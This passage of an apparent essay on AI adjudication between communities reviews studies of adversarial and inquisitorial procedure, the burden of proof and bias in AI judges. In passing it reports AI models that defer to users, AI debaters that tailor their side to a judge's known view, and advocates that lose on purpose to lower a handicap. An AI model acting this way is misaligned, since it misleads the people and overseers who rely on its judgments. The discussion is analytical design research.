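Damaska also describes a drawback of judge-led questioning. A judge has to study the file before he can question a witness usefully, and by then he has a theory of the case and may be more receptive to evidence that fits it. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind for longer, but he depends on lawyers who leave out whatever helps neither side. A witness who rehearses with a lawyer may also fill gaps in his memory with what the lawyer hopes to hear.

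### Experiments with students as lawyers

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker compared the two procedures in the laboratory. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) reports an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. They bought facts about the fight in five rounds, at rising prices, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who expected to earn more if their client won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured the student's side.

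Partisans bought more facts than the neutral students only when most of the evidence was against them. The judge received about the same number of different facts, 18 to 20, from every combination of lawyers, but the balance of those facts varied. The table gives the share that favoured one side, here called the first side.

| Lawyers | Evidence found: 50% for the first side | Evidence found: 25% for the first side |
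|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | about 50% | about 25% |
| Two partisans | about 50% | about 36% |
| Partisan for the first side, neutral opponent | 60% | about 33% |

When each side had a partisan lawyer, a lopsided record shifted towards the weaker side, because the lawyer with the worse evidence kept looking. Lind and colleagues point out that this corrects the record if it was lopsided by accident, but distorts it if the case itself is lopsided. If most of the early evidence favours Harbour only because Harbour keeps better files, for example, a determined search by Hillside's advocate corrects the record.

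In the last row, a partisan facing a neutral lawyer tilted the record towards his client by about ten points, whether the evidence was good or bad for that side. Something similar could happen if the adjudicator's neutral research replaced Hillside's advocate while Harbour kept its own. The research should therefore supplement Hillside's advocate.

The students all paid the same prices for facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one partisan has far more resources. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice* (1975), add that a real lawyer has many cases and may neglect an unpromising one instead of working harder on it. That objection is weaker for an AI advocate, which can work on all its cases at once if somebody pays for the computing.

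In a 1972 experiment, some student judges were first prejudiced by reading a series of cases suggesting that violence like the defendant's was usually unlawful. All the judges then heard fifty facts about the tavern fight, half for each side, from either one presenter or two opposing ones. The prejudiced judges convicted more often when there was only one presenter. For the others, the number of presenters made no significant difference.

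Damaska objects that the judges heard statements they were to accept as true, so the experiment did not test how well either procedure finds facts. The case also had no right answer, so the prejudiced judges may have been correct. The experiment does suggest that a judge with a leaning is more likely to follow it when nobody argues the other side.

People also seem to like having advocates. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred a hearing with opposing lawyers, and that whether the judge was active or passive did not affect their sense of justice. If that holds for communities, an adjudicator could investigate without seeming less fair, provided both sides kept their advocates. But Diamond and Zeisel complain that the inquisitorial version in these experiments was sometimes a parody of European courts, where opposing lawyers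 also appear and suggest most of the evidence. They suspect the best procedure may lie between the extremes.

### Why a neutral investigator may find less

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) give an economic argument for paying partisans. Finding evidence takes effort that an employer can't observe, so pay has to depend on something visible, such as the ruling.

Suppose the framework hires one investigator for the case between Harbour and Hillside. Searching for evidence on one side takes effort he values at 10 credits and succeeds half the time. The adjudicator rules for a community if it sees evidence only for that community, and otherwise leaves things as they are. If the framework pays the investigator for a clear ruling, he stops once he finds evidence for one side, because evidence for the other would cancel it and he would lose his pay. If the framework pays him when things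 stay as they are, he does best by not searching. No payment that depends only on the ruling makes him search both sides properly.

Now suppose the framework hires two partisans and pays each only if his side wins. If both search, each side wins a quarter of the time, so a prize of slightly more than 40 credits makes searching worthwhile. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends this work to cases where pay depends on the evidence an agent brings, and concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

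The argument is weaker for an AI investigator. It needs no salary, and the framework can log every search and rerun the investigation to see whether it stopped early. But if its developers rewarded firm conclusions during training, the AI might still stop looking once it had one.

Partisans also tend to believe their own side. The University of Southern California's Gould School of Law describes an experiment in which people who investigated for the prosecution were much more likely to think a student guilty than people who investigated for the defence, while people given neutral instructions fell in between. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests more generally that playing a partisan role skews how legal actors interpret evidence. Two partisans may therefore find more evidence than one neutral investigator would but interpret it less reliably, which is a reason to let them search and have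 someone else judge.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, concludes that adversarial procedure is strictly better than inquisitorial procedure, even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can choose which side has to prove its claim and then learn something from that side's silence.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that Harbour's archive contains records showing that leavers paid without hardship, and a 90% chance that Harbour would find such records if they existed. If Harbour produces none, the probability that they exist falls to about 9%. If the adjudicator searches instead, and would find existing records only half the time, a failed search lowers the probability only to 33%. The working-paper version, *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1997), finds increasing returns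 to improving a party's information but not to improving the arbitrator's. The inference from Harbour's silence requires that Harbour can withhold records but can't forge them.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor, and find that neither procedure is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitor takes the average of a sample. The difference matters when resources are unequal. If Harbour looks through a thousand files and Hillside through ten, Harbour's best file will probably be more striking than Hillside's, even if the archive as a whole favours neither. The inquisitor's average isn't biased by how many files each side can search.

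Demougin and Deffains's *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* finds that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But under that procedure the parties' wealth limits their spending on investigation, which can produce large inequalities. The inquisitorial rule lets the state control all of that spending, and for Hillside this may outweigh the higher social cost. In the earlier contest model, an adjudicator that added 200 units of research for each side would have the same effect as a free advocate of that size, and would restore Hillside's two-in-three chance if the stakes were equal.

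Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, tested Shin's prediction in the laboratory, using trials in which the decisive facts never come out. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier works that compared the two procedures experimentally, two of them by Block and his colleagues. All four examined how well the procedures find facts in a given set of disputes, and left out settlement and the cost of trials.

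### A procedure for an AI adjudicator

An AI adjudicator can combine the two approaches more easily than a human judge, because it can run many copies of itself that have no access to each other's work. The case between Harbour and Hillside might proceed as follows.

1. Several copies read the agreed facts and the shared rules, without any briefs. Each gives a provisional ruling, its reasons and how confident it is.
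2. Two more copies, with equal computing budgets, write the best case they can for each community.
3. Another copy reads the communities' briefs. It lists the points that the adjudicator had not thought of and those that the communities had missed.
4. The adjudicator asks for evidence on the facts still in dispute and records any refusal.
5. Both communities receive every point and document that the adjudicator has added, with equal time and space to answer.
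6. A copy that took no part in the earlier steps reads the full record, with the parties in both orders, and rules. Its reasons have to name whatever changed the result since the first step.

The provisional ruling from the first step provides a baseline. If it favoured Hillside and the final ruling favours Harbour, the communities can ask which new fact or argument made the difference. If the adjudicator can't name one, the change probably came from how the arguments were worded. Using a fresh copy for the last step addresses Damaska's worry about early theories of the case, because the copy has no memory of the first step, unlike a human judge, who can't forget the file he has read.

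The request for evidence may help Hillside most. The shared rules could require Harbour to let the adjudicator survey its residents confidentially, which Hillside could not do without Harbour's permission.

The fifth step extends the German duty to raise overlooked points, because the adjudicator's own research can be wrong. If the adjudicator found the clause on debts and ruled on it at once, Hillside would have no chance to answer it. Harbour's advocate will write the better answer here too, but at least both sides will be answering the same point.

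Current models would do parts of this badly. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, could play US Supreme Court justices and ask the next question in real hearings from 2024. In one test, the researchers rewrote the advocate's last answer so that he was rude, provoked the justice politically, or switched to arguing for the other side. Even the best simulated justices objected to the rudeness less than 40% of the time, and to the other two less than 10%.

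*Facts & Fictions*, a summary of the work by Zhang and colleagues, explains that training on human preferences tends to discourage models from disagreeing with the user. An adjudicator with this habit might not notice, or might not mention, that Harbour's advocate had started using "prevent" in a new sense.

The simulated justices also missed many of the issues. The researchers had each simulator question the advocates repeatedly as each of the nine justices, based on their opening statements, and compared its questions with the issues that came up in the real argument. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of these issues. But the best one covered every part of an issue only 41% of the time, so an adjudicator that relied on its own list of points would miss a lot.

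The models did better at spotting errors in reasoning. In seven of ten categories, the best of them challenged more than 80% of the errors the researchers had planted. All the models struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples, which are the most likely flaws in Harbour's table of leavers. They also almost never asked hypothetical questions, although these are a good way to find out what a rule means. A judge might ask Harbour whether a debt of one month's wages would prevent someone from leaving, and then about a debt of forty years' wages.

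These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A model playing a justice may not have accepted everything it let pass, because its task was to ask a question, not to decide the case. Models caught more errors when the prompt told them to pick on even small flaws in logic. Giving AI agents access to the case files helped them catch false statements about the law, but access to the open web did not reliably help. A designer could have a separate copy of the model look only for changes of position and for people missing from the data.

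### If the adjudicator already knew every argument

One might expect the problem to disappear as adjudicators improve. An advocate should be able to change a ruling only by giving the adjudicator a reason it lacks, and a sufficiently able adjudicator would already have thought of every reason an advocate could offer. The advocacy ratio would then fall to 1, and Harbour's money would give it no advantage.

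Advocates may already have almost nothing to add when a clear rule applies to agreed facts. In Posner and Saran's car accident case, GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, so an advocate could not have improved its choice.

For other cases, the conclusion depends on how much the adjudicator searches compared with the advocates. Suppose that the founding documents contain one obscure clause that favours Harbour and another that favours Hillside, and that each search has a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a given clause. Harbour's advocate makes 10,000 searches for clauses that help its side, and Hillside's makes 100. Harbour's clause reaches the record 99% of the time and Hillside's 5%. If the adjudicator makes 1,000 searches for each side, Hillside's figure rises to 42%, which is still far below Harbour's. The gap closes only when the adjudicator searches about as much as the richest advocate.

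A better model doesn't change this if Harbour can buy the same one. Harbour's advocate also has to search for only one side, whereas the adjudicator has to search for both. A better model would change this if the adjudicator could then find every relevant clause in a few searches, however many searches Harbour made. That could happen with a short founding text, but is less likely when the relevant material includes years of rulings and thousands of files.

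Greater ability also doesn't give the adjudicator access to private evidence. It can infer that some people probably stayed in Harbour because of the debt, but it can't infer how many did or what they gave up. It can ask them, but the woman who stayed for eleven years may talk more freely to Hillside's advocate than to the institution that will decide the case.

Knowing every argument also doesn't settle what a contested rule means. Damaska observes that a finding about a car's speed can be true, while a finding about the driver's carelessness can only be correct or incorrect within a legal framework. Whether a debt "prevents" someone from leaving is a similar question, and two judges who knew all the arguments could still disagree because they valued contracts and freedom of movement differently. An adjudicator that knew every argument would no longer be swayed by the better advocate, but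 it would be following its own values, which no community chose.

Some arguments would still take too much computation to check, including the obfuscated arguments that arise in debate. If Harbour has as much computing power as the adjudicator, it can write an argument that the adjudicator lacks the computing power to check in full.

### The adjudicator's own leanings

An adjudicator's rulings depend more on its own dispositions when it relies less on the parties. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test of AI models on 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Panels of online jurors had already decided the disputes through a service called Kleros, and the models received the same decision rules as the jurors.

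Of 99 cases, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' own results. The customers' odds were more than five times as high with Claude (14 to 85) as with ChatGPT (3 to 96). By this measure, the choice of judge mattered more than Harbour's advocacy ratio of four.

Updating the model also changed the results. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases, but ten of the eleven verdicts that changed went from favouring the customer to favouring the company. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In one case, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

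Neither reading is absurd, and there is no answer key to show which model was right. The cases also come from a single company, and the article's three authors run or advise Kleros. But the test shows how a model's view of who has to prove what can change the outcomes of a whole class of cases. If the adjudicator required Hillside to document that the debt kept people in Harbour, Hillside would probably lose, because people who stay produce few documents. Giving both sides equal advocates would not help, and a swap test would not reveal the cause.

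A company that knows which model tends to favour it has a reason to name that model in its contracts, as Wolters Kluwer's article points out. Harbour would have the same reason to lobby for a model that favours it, and the choice of adjudicator would affect every later case. The article suggests telling the parties which model and version will decide, letting them challenge it, and using panels of several models, perhaps dozens, since models are much cheaper than human arbitrators.

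A panel cancels out only the leanings that its members don't share. Every model in the test ruled for the company in at least 85 of the 99 cases. The company may usually have been right, but the models may also have shared a preference for the party with better records. If they did, adding more models would make the panel more consistent but no fairer.

Models that learned from similar text are especially likely to share a vocabulary. If that text contains a lot about loans and contracts but little about how a small community like Hillside thinks about leaving, the adjudicator will write a better case for Harbour in the second step of the procedure. A designer can test for this by having one strong advocate write briefs for many communities and measuring what share of the points the adjudicator had already thought of. If the adjudicator anticipates 90% of the points for communities like Harbour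 but only 60% for communities like Hillside, its own research will favour Harbour. Hillside's brief and its rights to add points and correct the adjudicator's summary then matter more.

The advocates may not be able to argue the adjudicator out of a leaning. Opposing presenters reduced the effect of prejudice in the 1972 experiment, but when Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief beforehand, it chose the true statement even less often after a debate. Looking for leanings before the hearing is safer. Whoever runs the framework could keep a fixed set of past disputes, test each new version of the adjudicator on all of them, and publish the verdicts that change. If ten out of eleven changes favoured communities that charge people for leaving, Hillside could object before the new version decided its case.

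## Weighing the case with the advocacy gap in mind

However thoroughly the adjudicator investigates, the record will still have gaps, and more of them will be on Hillside's side. The adjudicator can allow for that as it weighs the case. The mildest correction is to read a missing document differently depending on which side failed to produce it. The most drastic is to estimate the factor by which Harbour's advocate raises its odds, and divide Harbour's odds by that factor.

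### What a missing document means

Suppose Harbour has surveyed its former members and knows what share of them paid the charge without hardship. It can withhold the survey but can't forge one. If the adjudicator treats silence as an average result, about 50%, Harbour will publish any figure above that. A sceptical adjudicator will then infer from silence that the figure is below 50%, perhaps 25% on average, so Harbour does better to publish a figure of 40% than to say nothing. The adjudicator then infers an even lower figure from silence, and this reasoning repeats until Harbour stays silent only when the figure is close to zero. Economists call this unravelling, and it lets the adjudicator learn the truth from a party that would prefer to hide it.

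Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, show that this works only if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the party wants. Such a decision-maker may not need a second party at all. If it is naive or poorly informed, competition between several parties is generally not enough to bring out all the relevant facts, but it can be when their interests are sufficiently opposed, as Harbour's and Hillside's are. Any document that bears on the ruling helps one of them, and that one will produce it.

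That last step assumes that the community a document would help actually has the document. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (Demougin and Fluet, 2007) points out that unravelling is straightforward only if the court knows that both litigants have all the evidence, and if submitting it costs little compared with the stakes. When a party may simply not have found the evidence, its silence could be innocent, so a party that is hiding evidence can go undetected.

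Hillside will often have an innocent explanation for not producing evidence, because it is less able to find it. In the earlier example, Harbour had a 90% chance of finding any helpful records, so its silence cut the probability that they existed from 50% to 9%. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that letters from people who stayed because of the debt exist, but Hillside would find them only 30% of the time. Hillside's silence multiplies the even odds by 0.7, the chance that it would have missed the letters if they existed, which leaves a probability of 41%. An adjudicator that assumed each community finds 60% of what exists would put both probabilities at 29%, which is about three times too high for Harbour and well below the correct figure for Hillside.

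The difference matters even more when one document could favour either side. Suppose everyone knows that a visiting researcher once surveyed Harbour's residents, but neither community produces the survey. It was equally likely to favour either community, and each would find it at the same rate as before. There was a 5% chance that the survey would favour Harbour and Harbour would miss it, and a 35% chance that it would favour Hillside and Hillside would miss it. So the odds are seven to one that the missing survey favours Hillside.

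These inferences depend on the accuracy of the 90% and 30% figures. A designer can estimate such figures by hiding documents in practice archives and counting how many each advocate finds. But practice archives are tidier than real ones, and an adjudicator that is unsure of the figures should draw a weaker conclusion from silence.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) describes an arbitrator who must set a plaintiff's compensation using only what the two parties submit. The arbitrator can verify their documents but not how much each party knows. This prevents unravelling, in which parties disclose everything because the arbitrator would treat any omission as concealment. The arbitrator can still follow a fairly simple decision rule, and Shin shows how it should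 change with the parties' information.

In the survey example, the change goes against the better-informed side. If neither community produces the survey, the adjudicator should assume that it favours Hillside, so in effect Harbour has the burden of proving otherwise. The burden should become lighter as the gap closes. If a better public advocate raised Hillside's chance of finding the survey to 80%, the odds that it favours Hillside would fall from 7:1 to 2:1. If both sides were equally likely to find it, its absence would not be evidence for either, and there would have to be some other reason for placing the burden on one side.

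Demougin and Fluet show why it can be worth announcing the burden of proof in advance. Their example is a patient who sues a doctor and can usually offer only basic evidence, while the doctor may have more. If the court presumes negligence on the basic evidence unless the doctor answers it, patients will sue, careful doctors will produce their records, and a doctor who stays silent probably was negligent, so the presumption is justified. If the court instead rejects claims that rest on basic evidence alone, a doctor has no reason to produce more, because he expects to win anyway. The court then learns nothing from his silence and is again justified in rejecting the claim. Both practices sustain themselves, but the second gives doctors less reason to be careful. Announcing in advance that the burden is on the doctor leads everyone to the first.

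The adjudicator between Harbour and Hillside could slip into the worse practice even if it is unbiased. If it never infers anything from Harbour's silence, Harbour will keep its archive closed whatever it contains, and the adjudicator will then be right to infer nothing from the silence.

Demougin and Fluet also examine a more active judge, who tells the parties how he will rule if no further evidence arrives. In their model this removes the need for general rules about the burden of proof, which can't fit every case anyway. The adjudicator might tell Harbour that, on the present record, it will find that the debt keeps people from leaving. Harbour then knows it will lose the point if it stays silent, so its silence becomes informative. This takes one message and a few days.

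None of this lowers the standard of proof for the weaker side. Demougin and Fluet find that courts should decide which account the evidence makes more likely, however unequal the parties are. They also keep the rule that excludes evidence of a general tendency, so the adjudicator couldn't reason that rich communities usually overcharge their leavers. Inequality changes only what the adjudicator should conclude from a thin file. Their court aims to give people the best incentive to take care, not to make the fewest errors, but that suits a framework meant to discourage communities from imposing unlawful charges in the first place.

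### Communities that kept no records

Sometimes a community produces no documents because it never wrote any. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with this problem in 1997, in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*. Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. Much of their evidence that their ancestors had lived there was oral, including the *adaawk*, formal histories that Gitksan houses pass down, and the *kungax*, songs and performances that tie the Wet'suwet'en to particular territories.

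In a trial that took 374 days, the judge admitted the oral histories but gave them almost no independent weight. The Supreme Court held that this was an error and, partly for that reason, ordered a new trial, which never took place. Chief Justice Lamer wrote that courts must adapt the law of evidence so that oral histories stand on an equal footing with the historical documents judges are used to, because otherwise peoples who kept no written records would face an impossible burden of proof.

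The court set a limit four years later in *Mitchell v. M.N.R.*, in which a Mohawk chief claimed a right to bring goods across the St. Lawrence River without paying duty. The court held that judges should not undervalue oral history, but should not strain it to support more than it can. It rejected the claim because there was little evidence of any kind that his ancestors had traded across the river.

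That seems the right balance for Hillside. The story of the woman who stayed in Harbour for eleven years should count as evidence as much as Harbour's table does, but it doesn't show how many others stayed. A designer can check this by giving the adjudicator the same fact as a spoken account in one hearing and as a table row in another. If the verdict depends on the format, the adjudicator is making the same mistake as the trial judge.

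A rule that makes allowances for missing records also rewards communities for not keeping them. Harbour could stop asking people why they leave, then plead that it has nothing to produce. The adjudicator therefore has to ask why the records don't exist. A small community that passes on its history by word of mouth has a good answer, but one that records every payment and nothing about hardship doesn't. Human courts often assume the worst when a party has destroyed evidence, and an adjudicator could do the same when a party has deliberately avoided creating it.

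### Reading doubtful words against one side

Burdens of proof help with facts, but whether a debt "prevents" someone from leaving is a question of meaning, and courts have presumptions for that too. Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, a judge reads a doubtful term in a contract against the party that wrote it, often an insurance company. The drafter could have been clearer, and the rule gives it a reason to be clearer next time. In Canada, *Nowegijick v. The Queen* (1983) established that courts should resolve doubtful expressions in treaties and statutes about Indigenous peoples in those peoples' favour.

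Harbour drafted the agreements under which its pupils owe the charge, so the adjudicator could fairly read their vague terms against Harbour. But the word "prevent" appears in a rule that all the communities adopted, so unless Harbour's negotiators supplied the wording, Harbour is no more responsible for it than Hillside is. A better presumption would favour whoever wants to leave, because the framework depends on people being able to leave.

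A presumption multiplies one side's odds of winning by a fixed amount. If it doubled the odds of the side arguing for freedom to leave, Hillside's odds would rise from 1:2 to 1:1. Nobody would have to measure the advocates, so neither side could gain by pretending to be weak. But the presumption would help the side arguing for freedom to leave even when that side already had the stronger advocate. If Harbour were defending leavers in an evenly balanced case against a poor community, the same presumption would raise its chance of winning from 80% to 89%.

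A presumption also applies only to doubtful wording, so it has no effect if Harbour's advocate persuades the adjudicator that "prevent" has a plain meaning.

### Putting both briefs into the same words

The adjudicator could have one of its copies restate both communities' submissions in the same plain style, order and length, and then base its ruling on the restatements. This would preserve Harbour's arguments while removing the influence of its prose.

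AI models can write balanced case summaries. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, had OpenAI's o1 model summarise 500 American appeals. Each summary had to set out the facts and present both sides' best arguments with equal strength, without hinting at who had won. Even with this neutral wording, leading models sometimes named different winners when asked the identical question several times. Suttle and Lillis used the same summarising procedure to prepare their own cases.

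An adjudicator shouldn't adopt the instruction about equal strength. It suits an experiment on hard questions, but if Hillside has the better arguments, restating both sides as equally strong reduces its merits ratio from 2 to 1. The restatement should equalise style without changing strength. That requires the copy to distinguish style from strength, which the adjudicator also has trouble doing.

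Nobody seems to have tested whether restating both sides' arguments neutrally makes AI judges follow the stronger advocate less often. Formatting is the part of style with the clearest evidence of bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred an answer with formatting such as headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Telling the judges to reason step by step reduced the bias but left much of it. Removing the formatting from both briefs would take a few lines of code and lose little, so an adjudicator should do at least that.

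The closest experiment on wording is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which had AI models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies. Each complaint was rewritten in 36 styles, which varied with the supposed writer's age, education, social status and home area. AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more generous to complaints written in the styles of better-educated and higher-status people. Priest then had it rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in one plain, polite style before deciding. The education gap fell by 94% and the status gap by 87%, and the model responded to changes in the facts about as strongly as before.

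The same rewriting instead reversed the bias of Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy. Jev had slightly favoured the styles of older and better-educated writers, and after the rewriting it disfavoured them by nearly as much. The rewriting also didn't make GPT-4o-mini's decisions on individual complaints measurably more consistent across the 36 versions. Priest suggests that a neutral rewrite is just another wording, so the decision still depends on the words it happens to use.

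Restatement might remove any average advantage Harbour gets from its style, but each verdict would still depend partly on luck, and an unsuitable model could shift the advantage to Hillside. The gaps Priest started with were also under one percentage point in the share of complainants who received money, a much smaller problem than an advocate worth odds of four to one. Nobody in the experiment was arguing the opposite case or choosing words to win.

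Restatement would also leave in place any advantage that doesn't come from style. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, rested its main argument on the purpose of the law in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the other three. A faithful restatement would preserve that choice of what to argue. Suttle and Lillis say they can't measure how much of persuasion comes from legal content and how much from rhetorical form. If half of Harbour's advantage came from style, so that removing it cut the advocacy ratio from 4 to 2, restatement would raise Hillside's chance of winning from a third to a half.

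Restating an argument also won't help if the adjudicator doesn't follow it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that AI judges often misgraded students' real mathematics solutions. Rewriting 72 of the misgraded solutions in a standard format left 64 still misgraded, apparently because the judges had trouble with the students' reasoning rather than their writing. If Hillside thinks about leaving in a way that is rare in the adjudicator's training data, a tidier version of its brief will be just as unfamiliar.

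Personal testimony is probably most at risk from AI rewriting. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured how rewriting by three AI models changed 13 features of personal narratives. The average effect size was 1.16, which is large by statistical convention, and it was still 0.76 when the prompt asked the model to preserve the author's voice. That instruction did little to protect some features, including first-person pronouns. "I couldn't face it" might reach the adjudicator as "the resident had concerns about affordability". *CLEAR* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's tendency to make texts sound more positive could even turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. In Priest's experiment, at least one of two AI auditors found a changed fact in 6.5% of the neutral rewrites, though both found one in only 0.2%.

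A sensible compromise is for the adjudicator to restate the arguments but leave testimony in the witnesses' own words. Each community should be able to correct its restatement, but only where the meaning has changed, since otherwise Harbour's advocate would use the corrections to restore its polished wording. The adjudicator's own leanings may affect how well it restates each side. A designer can check whether restatement helps by running the swap test with and without it and comparing the advocacy ratios.

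### Dividing the odds

A designer might also tell the adjudicator to be sceptical of the stronger brief. Elasky and colleagues tried similar instructions with judges that had to decide whether a program was correct. They told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to work through an example itself, and to reject the program only if it could name an input on which the program failed. In a sample of rounds where both debaters thought the program was right but the judge changed its verdict to wrong, the judge had often invented its own counterexample and made arithmetic mistakes in it. With a larger model as judge, changing the instructions made almost no difference. If the adjudicator doubts something in Harbour's brief, it should therefore put the doubt to both sides before acting on it.

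An explicit handicap corrects for the advocacy gap more precisely. The adjudicator can get the uncorrected odds by hearing the dispute many times and counting the verdicts. With its stronger advocate, Harbour is ahead by two to one. Dividing those odds by the advocacy ratio of 4 gives one to two, so Hillside wins two times in three, as it would if the advocates were equal.

The result depends on using the right advocacy ratio. Suppose the two cases are equally good and the true ratio is 2, but the adjudicator believes it is 4. Without a handicap, Harbour would win two in three of these disputes. With the handicap, its odds of two to one become one to two, so Hillside wins two in three, which is an equal injustice to Harbour. The injustice is greater if the adjudicator always rules for the side with the better corrected odds, because Hillside then wins every such dispute.

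The table gives Hillside's chance of winning when the two cases are equally good.

| Ratio the adjudicator assumes | True ratio 1 | True ratio 2 | True ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handicap | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 50% |

A handicap is better than none only if the assumed ratio is smaller than the square of the true one. When the true ratio is 4, any assumed ratio below 16 helps, but when it is 1.7, as for the American government in the Supreme Court, an assumed ratio of 3 does more harm than good. This is a reason to choose a figure at the low end of the estimate. The 180 hearings of the earlier swap test put Harbour's ratio between about 2.7 and 5.9. If the adjudicator divides by 2.7 and the true ratio is 4, Hillside wins 57% of the time, which is less than it deserves but much more than the third it wins with no handicap.

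The ratio also differs from one question to another. When a rule is clear, the better advocate may add nothing, and a handicap then reduces odds that Harbour earned on the merits. If Harbour has a four-in-five chance of winning such a question on the merits, dividing its odds by 4 leaves it with an even chance. A handicap should therefore apply, if at all, to contested interpretations, and not to factual questions such as whether a leaver paid 300 credits or 400.

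### Good advocates and good cases

The handicap cannot be calculated from past results alone, because they reflect both the quality of the advocacy and the merits of the cases. Suppose that Harbour's advocate has won 80 of its 100 hearings. If the cases were evenly balanced, the advocacy ratio would be about 4. But the advocates may have been equally good, with the merits favouring Harbour by four to one, or the advocacy ratio and the merits ratio may each have been 2. A win record gives only the product of the two ratios, and more hearings of the same kind will not separate them. If Harbour settles its weak cases and fights its strong ones, a handicap based on its record will penalise it for having had the stronger cases.

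Researchers separate an advocate's skill from the strength of its cases by controlling who argues what. Reedi and colleagues had each AI debater argue both sides of every question, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random. A framework can do the same in real disputes, for example by choosing one minor dispute in ten by lot and assigning its advocates by lot from a common pool. A strong advocate would then receive good and bad cases equally often. If it still won 78% of its hearings, the strength of its cases couldn't explain that. The rotation of murder cases in Philadelphia allowed the same kind of comparison.

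Rotation needs only one hearing per dispute, unlike the swap test, and the hearings have real consequences. But the communities in the rotated disputes lose the right to choose who speaks for them, and a small community may reasonably object to having its case argued by an advocate that Harbour trained. The gap may also be smaller in minor disputes than in major ones, since Harbour spends more when it has more at stake.

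### Looking weak

Once a handicap exists, each community has a reason to manipulate it. Harbour has many small disputes, so it can lose a few on purpose without much harm. If that brings its measured ratio down from 4 to 2, it enters the case about leaving with a handicap of 2, and Hillside wins half the time instead of two-thirds. Hillside can cheat by earning its rating with a weak advocate and then using one as good as Harbour's. A handicap of 4 would then give it odds of eight to one instead of two to one.

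AI debaters already adapt to what they know about a judge. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side of a question to defend. The models were much more likely to switch sides when told that the judge held the opposite view. An advocate that knows how the framework calculates its handicap can adapt to that as well.

Harbour could also stay out of the case and let a small community with a similar charge and no history of litigation bring it, using research that Harbour had paid for. If the framework rated this community no higher than Hillside, there would be no handicap, and Hillside would again win one time in three. The rating therefore has to be based on who prepared the arguments rather than who signed them, which depends on honest disclosure.

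Even an accurate handicap can penalise honest preparation. Suppose the adjudicator adjusts it to the amount of argument each side submits, in the contest model with argument four times as expensive for Hillside. Any argument Harbour buys then raises the handicap enough to cancel the gain in Harbour's odds. Neither community gains anything by preparing, so neither prepares, and the adjudicator has to decide with almost no argument. A handicap of 4 that the framework fixes before the case begins avoids this. Extra argument is still worth as much as before, so both communities still spend 200 credits, and Hillside wins two times in three.

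Even a fixed handicap has to be updated as advocates improve. If Harbour finds a genuine clause this year and its rating rises, its true points will count for less next year. The same would happen to a small community that spent ten years training a good advocate. Updating the ratings only every few years would let communities benefit from improving for a while, but the handicaps would be out of date for longer.

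Someone also has to set the handicap. Harbour is ahead by two to one before any correction, so a handicap of 1.9 leaves it the favourite and one of 2.1 makes Hillside the favourite. Whoever can move the estimate that far can decide the case without changing the arguments. Doing so wouldn't take fraud, because the estimate depends on which disputes go into the test, which version of the adjudicator hears them, and how much computing the advocates may use. Large communities can press for a low handicap if they pay for the testing, and the many small ones can press for a high one if every community has one vote.

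The framework can fix each advocate's rating before anyone files a case, apply one published method to every community, and let Harbour and Hillside each nominate half of the test disputes. Both should also be able to rerun the test. But these safeguards don't remove the uncertainty in the estimate, which could still be enough to change a verdict.

It seems safer to use the handicap as a warning. The adjudicator can work out the verdict with and without it. If the verdicts match, the size of the handicap doesn't matter. If they differ, the adjudicator can hold another hearing with comparable advocates before it interprets the shared rule for everyone. Setting the handicap too high would then lead only to an unnecessary hearing.
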